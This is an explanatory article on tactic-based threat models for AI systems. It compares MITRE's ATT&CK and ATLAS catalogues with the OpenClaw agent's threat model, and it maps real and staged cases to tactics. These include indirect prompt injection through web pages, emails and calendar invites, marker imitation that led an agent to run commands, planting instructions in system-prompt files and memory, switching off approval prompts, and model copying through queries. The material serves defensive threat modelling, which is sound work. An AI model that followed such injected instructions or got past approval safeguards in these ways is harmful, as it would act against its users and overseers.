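# Tactic-based threat models for AI systems: grouping attacks from reconnaissance to impact, numbering them, and keeping the taxonomy current

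## What is a tactic-based threat model, and where did the idea come from?

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, what they could go after, how the attack would work and what the defenders do about it. A tactic-based threat model sorts possible attacks by the attacker's immediate goal, which security analysts call a tactic. Examples include getting into the system, running something on it, avoiding detection and taking data out. The approach comes from the defence of corporate networks, where its best-known form is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American research organisation MITRE opened to the public in 2015. MITRE also keeps a catalogue for AI systems, ATLAS, and the developers of the AI agent OpenClaw have organised their public threat model by ATLAS's tactics.

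### One threat, from tactic to procedure

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools and take actions over several steps. OpenClaw, an open-source example, receives messages from its users through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services, and it can fetch web pages, read email and run commands on a computer. MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw and stressed that it completes tasks across its users' systems "without continuous human oversight".

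This combination makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the model's input so that the model acts for the attacker. A language model receives its user's request and the text of a fetched page as a single sequence, so it may follow instructions in the page as if they came from the user. An attacker can inject instructions directly, by writing to the agent, or indirectly, by leaving them in something the agent will later read.

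Indirect prompt injection is threat T-EXEC-002 in OpenClaw's threat model. According to OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, the injected instructions could arrive through malicious web addresses, poisoned emails or compromised webhooks (automatic messages from other online services). The exposed parts are the page-fetching tool, the email intake and other external data sources. To defend against the attack, OpenClaw wraps fetched text in markers with random boundaries, normalises look-alike characters and adds a security notice. Otherwise, it relies on the model to resist the instructions. According to the entry, the recommended models largely respect the wrapper, but it is "soft guidance" that an adaptive attacker can wear down.

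A threat here is one such entry, a particular way someone could harm the system, whether or not anyone has done it yet. The other terms come from ATT&CK. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action and a technique as the "how". A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, and a procedure is the concrete way an attacker carried out a technique.

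There is a procedure for indirect prompt injection against OpenClaw. In a case that MITRE dates to 3 February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could imitate the markers OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model then silently called a tool that runs commands without restriction. The resulting script planted lasting instructions in the agent's later system prompts (the standing text a model receives before a conversation), which let the attacker keep sending orders from a remote server.

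| Term | What it names | The OpenClaw example | An example from a Windows network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's immediate goal | Execution (AML.TA0005) | Credential access |
| Technique | A general way of reaching that goal | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Dumping credentials from the operating system |
| Sub-technique | A more specific form of the technique | Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Dumping them from the memory of the login process |
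| Procedure | One attacker's actual implementation | HiddenLayer's web page (case AML.CS0051) | A known hacking group doing this with a Windows scripting tool |

The levels are less neatly separated in practice than they look in the table. A procedure is what happened in a particular attack, and it can involve several techniques and tactics. The attack through HiddenLayer's page began with injected instructions, then established persistent access and ended in remote control, so filing the whole case under Execution would leave out most of the attack.

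T-EXEC-002 is a threat ID, a fixed label for one entry. It consists of a prefix, a code for the tactic and a running number. OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model* lists eight tactic codes, from RECON for reconnaissance to IMPACT for damage or disruption, and leaves assigning the IDs to the project's maintainers. Other documents can use the ID to refer to the threat without describing it again. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates T-EXEC-002 high for both likelihood and impact in one table, and elsewhere joins it to T-EXFIL-001 in an "attack chain" in which the agent fetches a poisoned page, follows the instructions in it, and sends data to the attacker.

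### Public taxonomies and project threat models

The entry for T-EXEC-002 also has an ATLAS label, AML.T0051.001. The two labels come from different kinds of document, but they are easy to mistake for two names for the same thing, especially because OpenClaw's page has "MITRE ATLAS" in its title and takes its groups from there.

ATLAS and ATT&CK are public taxonomies of behaviour that defenders and researchers have seen across many victims, and they give organisations shared names for it. OpenClaw's document is a project threat model, which lists what could happen to one system. For each of its 22 threats, it records the affected components, existing defences and remaining risk. ATLAS could not supply these details because they depend on how developers built OpenClaw. The document also maps T-EXEC-002 to AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS, so readers unfamiliar with OpenClaw can see that other agents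 face the same behaviour.

Mappings are often not one to one. OpenClaw's maintainers map both T-EXEC-001 and T-EXEC-003 to AML.T0051.000, the ATLAS sub-technique for direct prompt injection. T-EXEC-001 covers direct prompt injection in general, while in T-EXEC-003 the attacker uses injected text to change the values the agent passes to a tool. The project has reason to list them separately because it counters the first mainly with pattern detection, content wrapping and the model's robustness, and the second by asking a person to approve dangerous commands.

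A team would be negligent if it waited for an attack before listing it in a project threat model, whereas a public taxonomy that listed every imaginable attack would lose its value as a record. A public taxonomy is also a poor to-do list for defenders. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, the paper that sets out the catalogue's design, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues at MITRE (2018) offer the catalogue as a foundation for specific threat models but warn that covering every technique is unrealistic. Some techniques are routine administrative tasks, such as checking a computer's network settings, and an alarm on each instance would overwhelm the analyst.

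MITRE's OpenClaw investigation falls somewhere between a project threat model and the public catalogue. It examined a single product but produced material for the catalogue, including seven new techniques. MITRE described these as "unique to OpenClaw", which is a slightly odd description for entries in a shared taxonomy. It also reported that all the techniques it listed had already been shown or used elsewhere.

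### From the kill chain to ATT&CK

People divided attacks by the attacker's goals before ATT&CK existed. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin published an influential early version in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, drawing on intrusions that the company's response team had observed from 2004 to 2010. They focused on the "advanced persistent threat", a well-funded group that pursues the same targets for years. They argued that standard practice failed against such groups because it was wrongly based on the assumptions that the response should begin after the break-in and that the break-in came from a fixable flaw.

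They borrowed their alternative from American military doctrine, which describes the targeting of an enemy as a chain of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the intruder and defined an "intrusion kill chain" of seven phases:

1. reconnaissance, the choice and study of a target;
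2. weaponization, the packaging of malicious software into something deliverable, such as a document;
3. delivery, by email attachment, website or USB stick, for example;
4. exploitation, which sets off the intruder's code;
5. installation of a lasting way in;
6. command and control, a channel back to the intruder;
7. actions on objectives, typically the theft of data.

A defender can stop an intruder who has to complete all seven stages by blocking any one of them. The model also implies that an intruder with a "zero-day", an exploit that nobody has seen before, gains little from it if they reuse an old delivery route or control server that the defenders already block. Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders.

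That conclusion depends on the attacker having to pass through every phase in order. With an agent, the path can be as short as OpenClaw's chain from T-EXEC-002 to T-EXFIL-001, in which the agent fetches a page and sends out data. The attacker installs nothing and needs no control channel, because the agent already has the access and the tools. ATT&CK dropped the fixed order, and MITRE explains that a single intrusion may not include every tactic.

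ATT&CK grew out of the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX), a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 inside a live part of its own corporate network. In regular exercises, one team imitated known attackers and another tried to find them in the monitoring data. The researchers assumed that the intruder was already inside, a principle known as "assume breach", and judged their work by asking, "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" To answer this, they needed a shared list of documented behaviour that the attacking team could use to write scenarios and the defending team could use to score its progress. Strom and colleagues date the first version of that list, which dealt mainly with Windows networks, to September 2013. MITRE released it publicly in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

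In April 2018, the part of ATT&CK that covers corporate networks had 219 techniques, according to the first edition of Strom and colleagues' paper. The October 2026 version has 227, and most of the added detail is in its 479 sub-techniques, a level that did not exist in 2018 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The number of tactics has risen only from 9 to 15 since the first release.

### The three founding ideas

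Strom and colleagues name three ideas at the core of ATT&CK, and each goes back to those exercises.

ATT&CK takes the attacker's perspective. Many security models start from the defender's side, with the properties a system should have or a score for how severe a flaw is. These give an analyst little help in working out what attack an alert might be part of. Someone who has just collected passwords will probably want to move to another machine, and an analyst who knows this can put the alert in context and look for what could happen next.

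The catalogue also draws largely on public reports of real intrusions, with some entries from offensive research into methods that attackers are likely to adopt. This keeps out attacks that are possible in theory but too difficult or useless for anyone to attempt. However, the paper acknowledges that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. ATT&CK therefore mainly reflects what victims and security companies have chosen to publish, though MITRE tries to correct for this by considering unpublished evidence from contributors.

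ATT&CK sits at a middle level of abstraction. Above it are lifecycle models such as the kill chain, which describe the course of an attack well but do not show which individual actions an attacker takes, how one action leads to another, or which defences apply to which actions. Below it are databases of exploits and malicious software. Their entries are exact but very numerous, and contain little about when or why an attacker would use a particular one. A defender working only from these databases can do little more than scan for known flaws and patch them quickly.

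OpenClaw offers an example at each level. The kill chain would class the poisoned email in T-EXEC-002 as "delivery", but that term also covers an infected USB stick, so it is too broad to point an engineer to a specific defence. CVE-2026-25253 is at the other extreme. It is the public identifier for one flaw in certain versions of OpenClaw, which could give an attacker control of the whole machine after a single click on a malicious link. A patch can fix that flaw and leave every other attack route open. "Indirect prompt injection" is in between. It applies to any agent that reads outside content, but it is specific enough to have a matching defence. MITRE pairs it with restricting the tools an agent may call when it is handling untrusted data.

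A technique at this level still includes many procedures, so a defender who can detect one of them may miss the others. In Strom and colleagues' network-settings example, a team that watches only for the usual Windows command will miss an attacker who gets the same information with a different command.

### ATLAS

The design paper was partly for people who wanted to build similar catalogues in other fields, and in October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, with 11 other organisations, released one for machine learning, called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports a survey of 28 businesses, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Security analysts in particular tended to regard the danger as futuristic. The matrix was written for these analysts, and Microsoft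 said it copied ATT&CK's structure because they already knew it.

The AI version also kept the insistence on real cases. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed MITRE's AI and autonomy centre, told MITRE in an interview that anyone who just tries to imagine the universe of possible vulnerabilities will "never get anywhere". Studying actual attacks had already corrected some expectations. Microsoft had found that attackers who copied a model usually wanted to use the copy to work out how to evade the original, and that they combined attacks on the model with old methods such as phishing.

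In June 2021 MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. Christina Liaghati of MITRE told Eidson, in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, that the project needed a stronger name to encourage adoption. The release notes from MITRE (2021) list 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, and 14 of the 16 tactics came directly from ATT&CK. The July 2026 edition, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), also has 16 tactics, and all but AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging link to an ATT&CK counterpart. ATLAS therefore describes attacks on AI systems mostly with goals that analysts first wrote down for Windows networks.

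ATLAS has a looser standard of evidence than ATT&CK. MITRE (2023) bases it on observed attacks and on "realistic demonstrations" by red teams, the specialists who attack a system to test it. There may be little choice with a young technology, since a catalogue limited to criminal attacks would have been nearly empty in 2021. But this means that an entry isn't necessarily evidence of an attack outside a test. Security researchers produced all four OpenClaw cases that MITRE wrote up in February 2026, including HiddenLayer's. ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label, "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", and a reader who wants to know whether anyone has suffered a given attack outside a test has to check that label as well as the ID.

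## What does each tactic from reconnaissance to impact mean for an AI system?

ATLAS takes most of its tactics from ATT&CK, but the same goal can require quite different actions when the target is a model or an agent. In the July 2026 version of the ATLAS data (2026.07), MITRE arranges 16 tactics in the following order.

| Tactic | ATLAS ID | ATT&CK counterpart | Date of current record |
|---|---|---|---|
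| Reconnaissance | AML.TA0002 | TA0043 | January 2022 |
| Resource Development | AML.TA0003 | TA0042 | January 2022 |
| Initial Access | AML.TA0004 | TA0001 | January 2022 |
| AI Model Access | AML.TA0000 | none | May 2021 |
| Execution | AML.TA0005 | TA0002 | January 2022 |
| Persistence | AML.TA0006 | TA0003 | January 2022 |
| Privilege Escalation | AML.TA0012 | TA0004 | October 2023 |
| Defense Evasion | AML.TA0007 | TA0005 (now Stealth) | January 2022 |
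| Credential Access | AML.TA0013 | TA0006 | October 2023 |
| Discovery | AML.TA0008 | TA0007 | January 2022 |
| Lateral Movement | AML.TA0015 | TA0008 | October 2025 |
| Collection | AML.TA0009 | TA0009 | January 2022 |
| AI Attack Staging | AML.TA0001 | none | May 2021 |
| Command and Control | AML.TA0014 | TA0011 | April 2024 |
| Exfiltration | AML.TA0010 | TA0010 | January 2022 |
| Impact | AML.TA0011 | TA0040 | January 2022 |

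The two catalogues number their tactics independently, so AML.TA0005 is Execution while ATT&CK's TA0005 is Stealth.

The dates show when MITRE created each record in the current file, which is not always when the tactic first appeared. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes record that ATLAS had imported 14 tactics from ATT&CK at its launch. ATT&CK had exactly 14 tactics at that time, so the imports must have included the four whose present records date from 2023 to 2025. MITRE apparently removed those four and later brought them back. MITRE's September 2025 release had 15 tactics, and Lateral Movement brought the total back to 16 that autumn.

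The same file contains case studies, each with its own identifier. MITRE marks a case as an "incident" if real attackers were involved and as an "exercise" if researchers staged it.

### Reconnaissance and initial access

Reconnaissance means gathering information about an AI system to plan later steps. Much of this information is public because AI developers publish their research. Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) covers reading a company's papers and technical blogs to work out which kind of model the company uses. An attacker who knows that can build a similar model to practise on.

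With agents, the attacker may first have to find out whether there is an AI system at all. One form of Active Scanning (AML.T0006) is to write to a company's service addresses and check the replies for signs that an agent manages the inbox. In AML.CS0048, one of the four OpenClaw exercises, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for the title of the agent's control page and found hundreds of exposed installations.

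Initial access means gaining a foothold in the AI system. MITRE notes that the system could be a network, a phone or a device such as a sensor platform, and that the AI could run on the device or in the cloud. For an agent, the foothold can be a piece of text. In case study AML.CS0063, researchers at the security company SafeBreach sent a user a Google Calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asked Google's assistant, Gemini, about upcoming events, Gemini retrieved the title containing the instructions. The researchers didn't need the user's password, since anyone can send an invitation.

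Attackers can also get in through something the victim chooses to install. AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) covers tampering with the models, datasets, software, hardware and agent tools that developers obtain from others. In one real incident (AML.CS0053), someone published a working email tool for agents under the name of Postmark, an email delivery service that had not registered the name itself. Once the tool had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the publisher released a new version that secretly sent them a copy of every outgoing email. Checking the early versions at installation would have found nothing wrong.

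### Execution and persistence

MITRE defines execution as running malicious code embedded in AI artefacts or software. These artefacts include models and datasets, and some model files can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads them. In incident AML.CS0031, the security company ReversingLabs found such models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Their code opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the victim's machine. Hugging Face's scanner missed the models because it needed to read a whole file, and the attackers had apparently broken the files on purpose so that the code ran before the reading failed.

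MITRE also lists LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) under Execution, although injected text is not code in the usual sense. This is reasonable for an agent, because a sentence can trigger the same actions as a program. But Execution's definition still describes only "adversary-controlled code", so readers who rely on it would not expect to find prompt injection there.

The technique now has three sub-techniques: direct, indirect and triggered. Triggered instructions do nothing until a later event sets them off. In the Gemini exercise, the event was an ordinary reply from the user, such as "Thanks". The delay got around a safeguard that restricted what Gemini would do in the same turn it retrieved outside content.

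An attacker seeking persistence tries to keep a foothold through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. MITRE's examples for AI are poisoned training data and manipulated models. A defender could reinstall every server and leave both in place, because the foothold is in what the model has learned. The chatbot Tay (AML.CS0009) learned from its conversations on Twitter, so a group of users fed it racist language, partly through a function that made it repeat whatever they wrote. Tay then produced similar language unprompted in conversations with other people. MITRE records the users' actions as Poison Training Data (AML.T0020), under Persistence.

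Attackers can more easily leave something behind in agents that keep notes between conversations. In AML.CS0040, a researcher who publishes as Embrace the Red hid instructions in a shared Google document. When a user referred to the document, ChatGPT stored false facts in its memory, where they remained in later chats even though the model had not changed. MITRE lists this as a separate technique, AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), with sub-techniques for the agent's memory and for a conversation thread.

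### Defence evasion, and the two meanings of "evasion"

In machine learning research, an evasion attack makes a model give a wrong answer, typically by altering its input, while in network security evasion means avoiding detection. The two meanings coincide when the model is a security tool, such as a malware detector. MITRE wrote its definition of Defense Evasion for that case, describing an attacker who is "trying to avoid being detected by AI-enabled security software".

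In other cases, fooling the model serves a different goal. Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) therefore appears under three tactics:

- Defense Evasion, as in AML.CS0014, where researchers altered malicious files so that Kaspersky's detector passed most of them.
- Initial Access, as in AML.CS0004, where fraudsters turned photographs of their victims into videos with blinking eyes and got through a tax system's face recognition.
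- Impact, as in AML.CS0005, where researchers made online translation services drop sentences and produce vulgar words.

Anyone who searches only Defense Evasion for attacks on models will miss the second and third groups. They will also miss some attacks on security software, because MITRE does not apply the distinction consistently. In AML.CS0008, for example, it lists the bypass of Proofpoint's email protection under Impact, even though the target was an AI-enabled security product.

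The tactic also contains many techniques that have nothing to do with AI-enabled security software. In AML.CS0066, researchers at the security company Radware hid instructions for ChatGPT in an email as white text on a white background. The model could process the text, but the user could not see it and so did not detect the attack. MITRE puts this concealment under Defense Evasion (AML.T0068), along with jailbreaks (AML.T0054), in which an attacker gets a model to ignore its own safety rules. In practice, the tactic covers getting past any safeguard, whether a detector, a user or the model's own training. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which separates some of these goals, but ATLAS still has a single tactic.

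### Discovery, and how it differs from reconnaissance

During discovery, an attacker tries to learn what the AI system consists of, what surrounds the point of entry and what they can control from there. On an ordinary network, this usually involves running system commands, but an attacker can simply ask an agent for the information. Once O'Reilly had access to an exposed OpenClaw control page, a chat message was enough to make the agent print the file with its system prompt (AML.T0069.002).

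A model's outputs can also reveal how it works. In the Proofpoint case, the researchers found that the filter left its scores in the headers of the emails it processed (AML.T0063), so they could send many emails and see how the model rated each one.

Reconnaissance and discovery both mean gathering information. The usual distinction is that reconnaissance happens before the attacker gets in and discovery happens afterwards. MITRE describes discovery as a "post-compromise" objective. During reconnaissance, an attacker might read a company's published paper about its fraud-detection model. During discovery, the attacker might get the company's customer-service agent to reveal which tools it can call.

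However, several of MITRE's own cases depart from this. In AML.CS0067, Microsoft's researchers attacked a version of the coding agent Claude Code that runs automatically on the software platform GitHub. MITRE records their study of its tools and triggers as discovery, although they did it before introducing any malicious content. They could do this because they had the agent's code. An attacker who can get the same software as the victim can learn how the victim's system works without touching it. For such products, the kind of information separates the two tactics better than the timing does. Reconnaissance is learning who uses the system and where, while discovery is learning how it works.

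### Collection and exfiltration

During collection, the attacker gathers AI artefacts and related information, typically from code repositories, stores of models and packaged software, and cloud storage. Exfiltration is the step in which the attacker steals that material by moving it out. Separating the two is useful because a defender who fails to prevent collection may still be able to stop exfiltration.

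The EchoLeak exercise (AML.CS0059) included both collection and exfiltration. Researchers at Aim Security sent an email with hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In the collection step (AML.T0085.000), the user later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email, searched the user's files and messages, and put sensitive information into its answer. In the exfiltration step (AML.T0077), the user did not have to click on anything. The answer contained an image whose web address included the sensitive information, so the user's software sent that information to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it outside the research.

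An attacker can also steal from a model by learning from its answers, without taking a file. Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) covers finding out whether a particular record was in the training data, reconstructing some of that data, and training a copy of the model. AML.CS0056 is an example of copying a model. Anthropic reported that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had sent its model Claude more than 16 million queries from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and trained their own models on the responses. A single query of this kind can look like normal use, so MITRE's suggested defences include limiting the rate of queries and monitoring for unusual patterns.

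### Impact

In ATLAS, impact means manipulating, interrupting, eroding confidence in or destroying AI systems and data. The ATT&CK definition is almost the same but doesn't include eroding confidence. Including it suits models because they can keep running normally while their answers become unreliable.

Agents make more direct damage possible. In AML.CS0046, HiddenLayer researchers placed instructions in a PDF file that made a computer-operating version of Claude delete the user's files (AML.T0101). In the Gemini exercise, injected instructions could make the assistant open windows and turn on a boiler. Another technique, AML.T0034, is running up the victim's bills, for example by getting an agent to make repeated tool calls.

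MITRE added the Impact tactic to ATT&CK in 2019 to cover attacks on integrity and availability, such as altering data or stopping a service. The name is misleading for readers who consider data theft one of the worst impacts of an attack, because ATT&CK puts theft under Exfiltration. If attackers steal a company's entire customer database but the company can carry on working, it has suffered no Impact in ATT&CK's sense.

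ATLAS is less strict about this. Its Impact tactic includes AML.T0048, a technique for wider harms such as financial losses, harm to users and the loss of a model's intellectual property. For the queries to Claude, MITRE records the querying under Exfiltration and the companies' acquisition of Claude's capabilities under Impact. Anyone who counts threats by tactic therefore has to avoid counting the same theft twice, as an action and as its consequence.

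### AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging

The oldest tactic records in the file, from May 2021, are for the two tactics without an ATT&CK counterpart. One is AI Model Access, in which an attacker tries to gain some level of access to a model. The highest level is full knowledge of the model's internals (AML.T0044). An attacker may instead query the model through an API (AML.T0040) or use a product that contains it (AML.T0047). The lowest level is access to the physical surroundings where the model's sensors collect data (AML.T0041).

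Much of this is ordinary use, which is why a catalogue of network intrusions had no place for it. Querying a model can give an attacker most of what they need, whereas visiting a company's website does little to help someone break into its network. In AML.CS0012, a red team first used its access to a face identification service's interface to find out which people the model could recognise. The team then designed a printed pattern and placed it in view of the camera, which required access only to the room, and the model misidentified people as the team had planned.

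In AI Attack Staging, the attacker uses knowledge of the target, and access to it, to tailor the attack. MITRE's examples include training a substitute for the target model, poisoning the target and crafting inputs to fool it. The researchers who attacked Proofpoint's email filter trained a substitute on the email scores they had collected (AML.T0005.001). They used it to find which words raised or lowered a score, then wrote malicious emails that the real filter rated favourably. Proofpoint could not observe the tests they ran on their own copy. MITRE says this is why some staging is hard to prevent.

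### The remaining five tactics

Resource development means creating, buying or stealing things for later use, including infrastructure, accounts and AI artefacts. For example, because developers often distribute large training datasets as lists of web addresses without the contents, an attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and put altered material there (AML.T0008.002). Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will receive it. Resource development overlaps somewhat with staging. MITRE treats writing a malicious prompt as resource development (AML.T0065), even when the attacker has tailored it to a single agent.

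MITRE's definitions of credential access and privilege escalation do not mention AI. Credential access is the theft of account names and passwords. One theft can yield more when the target is an agent, because an agent that works across many services needs credentials for all of them. On the installations in AML.CS0048, O'Reilly found a single unencrypted configuration file that could contain keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram, Slack and Signal (AML.T0083). Credentials for AI services are also valuable. In AML.CS0030, criminals used stolen ones to sell access to other people's cloud-hosted models, and the security company Sysdig estimated that the victim's costs could reach $46,000 a day.

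Privilege escalation means gaining higher permissions. MITRE's examples are administrator accounts and accounts with similar access, but an attacker who controls an agent may not need them. The SafeBreach researchers had no permission to operate the user's heating or lights, but Gemini did, so they used its permissions by giving it instructions. MITRE records this as privilege escalation through AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053). No account gained new rights, so monitoring for permission changes would not detect the attack.

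Lateral movement is moving from one part of the AI environment to another. MITRE names model registries, training pipelines and the databases that AI systems search as likely destinations. It also considers agents attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account. In the Radware exercise, the injected instructions made ChatGPT collect addresses from the victim's mailbox and send the same instructions to those contacts, whose own agents might then follow them.

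Command and control means communicating with compromised AI systems to direct them. Some attacks MITRE lists here do not fit that definition, because they use an AI service only to pass messages. In AML.CS0042, an incident, Microsoft's response team found malicious software that received orders and returned results through OpenAI's API. The compromised system was the victim's computer, where the attacker had been for months. In AML.CS0061, a demonstration, the messages passed through the public web versions of Grok and Microsoft Copilot. This method needed no account, so the defender could not cut the connection by cancelling one, and the traffic looked like an employee using a chatbot.

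### One attack on OpenClaw, step by step

A real attack can depart far from the order of the matrix, even though the layout, with Reconnaissance on the left and Impact on the right, makes the tactics look like stages. One example is HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw (AML.CS0051), which MITRE divides into 18 steps. It is one of the four exercises in the investigation that MITRE published in February 2026.

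| Steps | What happened | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers identified OpenClaw's public code repository as a source of configuration files. | Reconnaissance |
| 2 | They obtained the files. | Resource Development |
| 3–4 | They worked out which markers OpenClaw uses to control its model. | Discovery |
| 5–8 | They wrote two sets of instructions, registered a domain and put the material on a website. | Resource Development |
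| 9 | The victim mistook the site for an official one. | Defense Evasion |
| 10 | The victim asked for a summary of the page, and OpenClaw fetched it. | Initial Access |
| 11 | The model followed the instructions on the page. | Execution |
| 12 | Text that imitated the model's own reasoning got past its safety training. | Defense Evasion |
| 13 | OpenClaw downloaded and ran a script. | Execution |
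| 14 | The script added instructions to a file that forms part of the system prompt. | Persistence |
| 15 | The model followed the added instructions when the victim next used it. | Execution |
| 16 | The instructions affected every new conversation. | Persistence |
| 17 | OpenClaw fetched tasks from the researchers' server and carried them out. | Command and Control |
| 18 | The victim could no longer trust the agent to do as intended. | Impact |

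The attack uses nine of the sixteen tactics and moves backwards through the matrix four times. Discovery comes before Initial Access because the researchers could study OpenClaw's public code. The first Execution step takes control of the model, the second runs a program on the computer, and the third puts the planted instructions into effect. A defender therefore couldn't tell from an Execution alert alone how far the attack had progressed. If the alert came from step 11, blocking the web page might be enough. By step 15, the instructions were already in the system prompt, so the attack no longer depended on the page.

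Seven tactics do not appear in the recorded sequence. The researchers did not need Credential Access or Privilege Escalation because OpenClaw could already run commands for them. They also took no data, so there is no Collection or Exfiltration. However, the sequence shows only what they chose to demonstrate. At step 17, their server could send the agent new tasks, which a real attacker could have used to steal data or move on to other systems.

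After some preparation, the one-click attack on OpenClaw (AML.CS0050) went straight to Execution, when a malicious link ran a script in the victim's browser. The script stole an access token and used it to change the agent's settings. MITRE's account has no Initial Access or Impact step and ends with another Execution step. This attack and HiddenLayer's both used Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081), but for different purposes. HiddenLayer's researchers changed a file so that their instructions would last (Persistence), while the one-click script turned off the requirement for the user to approve dangerous commands (Defense Evasion).

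An attack can also branch. In the Radware exercise, ChatGPT's use of its connected services led both to the theft of the victim's data and to the messages that spread the attack. MITRE's data format records which steps each step leads to, so a case study can be a graph with several endings.

For the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE combined the four cases into one such graph and looked for techniques that recurred. The common ones included direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. If that is right, a defender could interrupt several attack routes at once by defending against these techniques, even without knowing the order in which an attacker will use them. However, the evidence is thin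 because it comes from four research exercises within ten days, and one of them, the one-click attack, did not use prompt injection.

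## How is it decided which tactic a threat belongs to?

A threat belongs under the tactic that matches what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point, even if the action looks like something else. For example, an attacker might use the same command to delete files for different reasons. Strom and colleagues classify this as File Deletion, under Defense Evasion, if the aim is to avoid detection, and as Data Destruction, under Impact, if the aim is to destroy the victim's data.

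ATLAS contains a similar pair in case AML.CS0036, where an attacker gains control of someone's account with an AI chat service. MITRE classes deleting messages to cover the attacker's tracks as Defense Evasion (AML.T0092), but deleting all the victim's chats so that the victim cannot use the service as Impact (AML.T0029).

A threat's immediate aim alone determines its tactic. MITRE therefore spread HiddenLayer's attack across nine tactics, although the end result was "a persistent, automated command & control implant".

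To apply the rule, an analyst has to know why the attacker took an action, and logs rarely record that. Strom and colleagues warn analysts not to assume that an attacker used a technique unless the report states it or nothing else could explain what happened. They allow MITRE, however, to list a technique under a tactic in the catalogue without a reported case if related techniques make that use plausible.

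Assigning a tactic is easier for the writer of a project threat model, who decides what the imagined attacker wants. The entry "the attacker makes the agent delete its logs" could fit more than one tactic, but adding "to hide earlier commands" makes clear which one applies.

### Four hard cases

One piece of text can get into an AI agent's system, take control of the model and change how it behaves later. MITRE usually divides such an attack into smaller steps, each with its own technique.

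| What the attacker does | ATLAS technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Puts instructions in a public form or inbox that the agent reads | AML.T0093 | Initial Access |
| Gets the model to follow them | AML.T0051 | Execution |
| Stores instructions or false facts in the agent's memory | AML.T0080 | Persistence |
| Steals a token from the agent's settings | AML.T0083 | Credential Access |
| Uses a stolen token to enter another service | AML.T0091 | Lateral Movement |
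| Turns off the agent's approval prompt | AML.T0081 | Defense Evasion |
| Runs commands through the agent's tools | AML.T0053 | Execution |

Prompt injection could plausibly count as either initial access or execution. MITRE writes that it can be "an initial access vector to the LLM", but ATLAS lists it only under Execution and has separate techniques for delivering the text. In case study AML.CS0039, researchers used a company's public help portal to post a support ticket containing instructions, which MITRE records as Initial Access. A support engineer later used Claude to help resolve the ticket, and Claude followed the instructions, which MITRE records as Execution. Separating the two steps is useful here because a defender could have removed the ticket before any model read it.

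When an attacker writes to the agent directly, the message takes effect almost as soon as it arrives. But OpenClaw files both direct and indirect injection under Execution, so someone who reads only its three Initial Access threats will not find a poisoned email, even though that email could be an outsider's first contact with the agent.

ATLAS classifies **poisoned memory** as Persistence because the attacker wants the change to last. Acting on the memory is a separate step, classified as Execution in HiddenLayer's attack. The case in which a shared Google document gave ChatGPT false memories (AML.CS0040) has no second Execution step, probably because the memories were false facts and not commands. It ends under Impact, with the victim being misled.

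The same case shows that one technique can serve two goals in one attack. MITRE lists AML.T0093 first as Initial Access, when the researcher shared the document, and again as Persistence, because the instructions stayed in the document and could affect other users.

Token theft is harder to place in a scheme without a credential-access group. In AML.CS0036, the attacker read a token from a chat application's memory (Credential Access) and used it to log in to the service behind the application (Lateral Movement). OpenClaw's threat model has neither group and lists token theft under Initial Access, as T-ACCESS-003. An earlier version lists malware, unauthorised access to the device and exposed backups as ways to steal a token.

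With the first two of these, the attacker already has a foothold on the device, so the theft is "initial" only with respect to OpenClaw. The maintainers have in effect classified the threat by the attacker's next goal, getting into the agent. That is reasonable given the groups they have, but they also list credential harvesting by a malicious add-on as T-EXFIL-003, so a reader looking for credential theft has to check both groups.

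**Bypassing an approval prompt** is Execution in OpenClaw's scheme (T-EXEC-004). By the general rule, it fits better under Defense Evasion because the immediate goal is to get past a safeguard. MITRE classed the one-click attack's change to the approval setting as Defense Evasion. OpenClaw's choice looks odder in its own attack chain, where prompt injection (T-EXEC-001) leads to the approval bypass (T-EXEC-004) and then to command execution, which OpenClaw classes as Impact (T-IMPACT-001).

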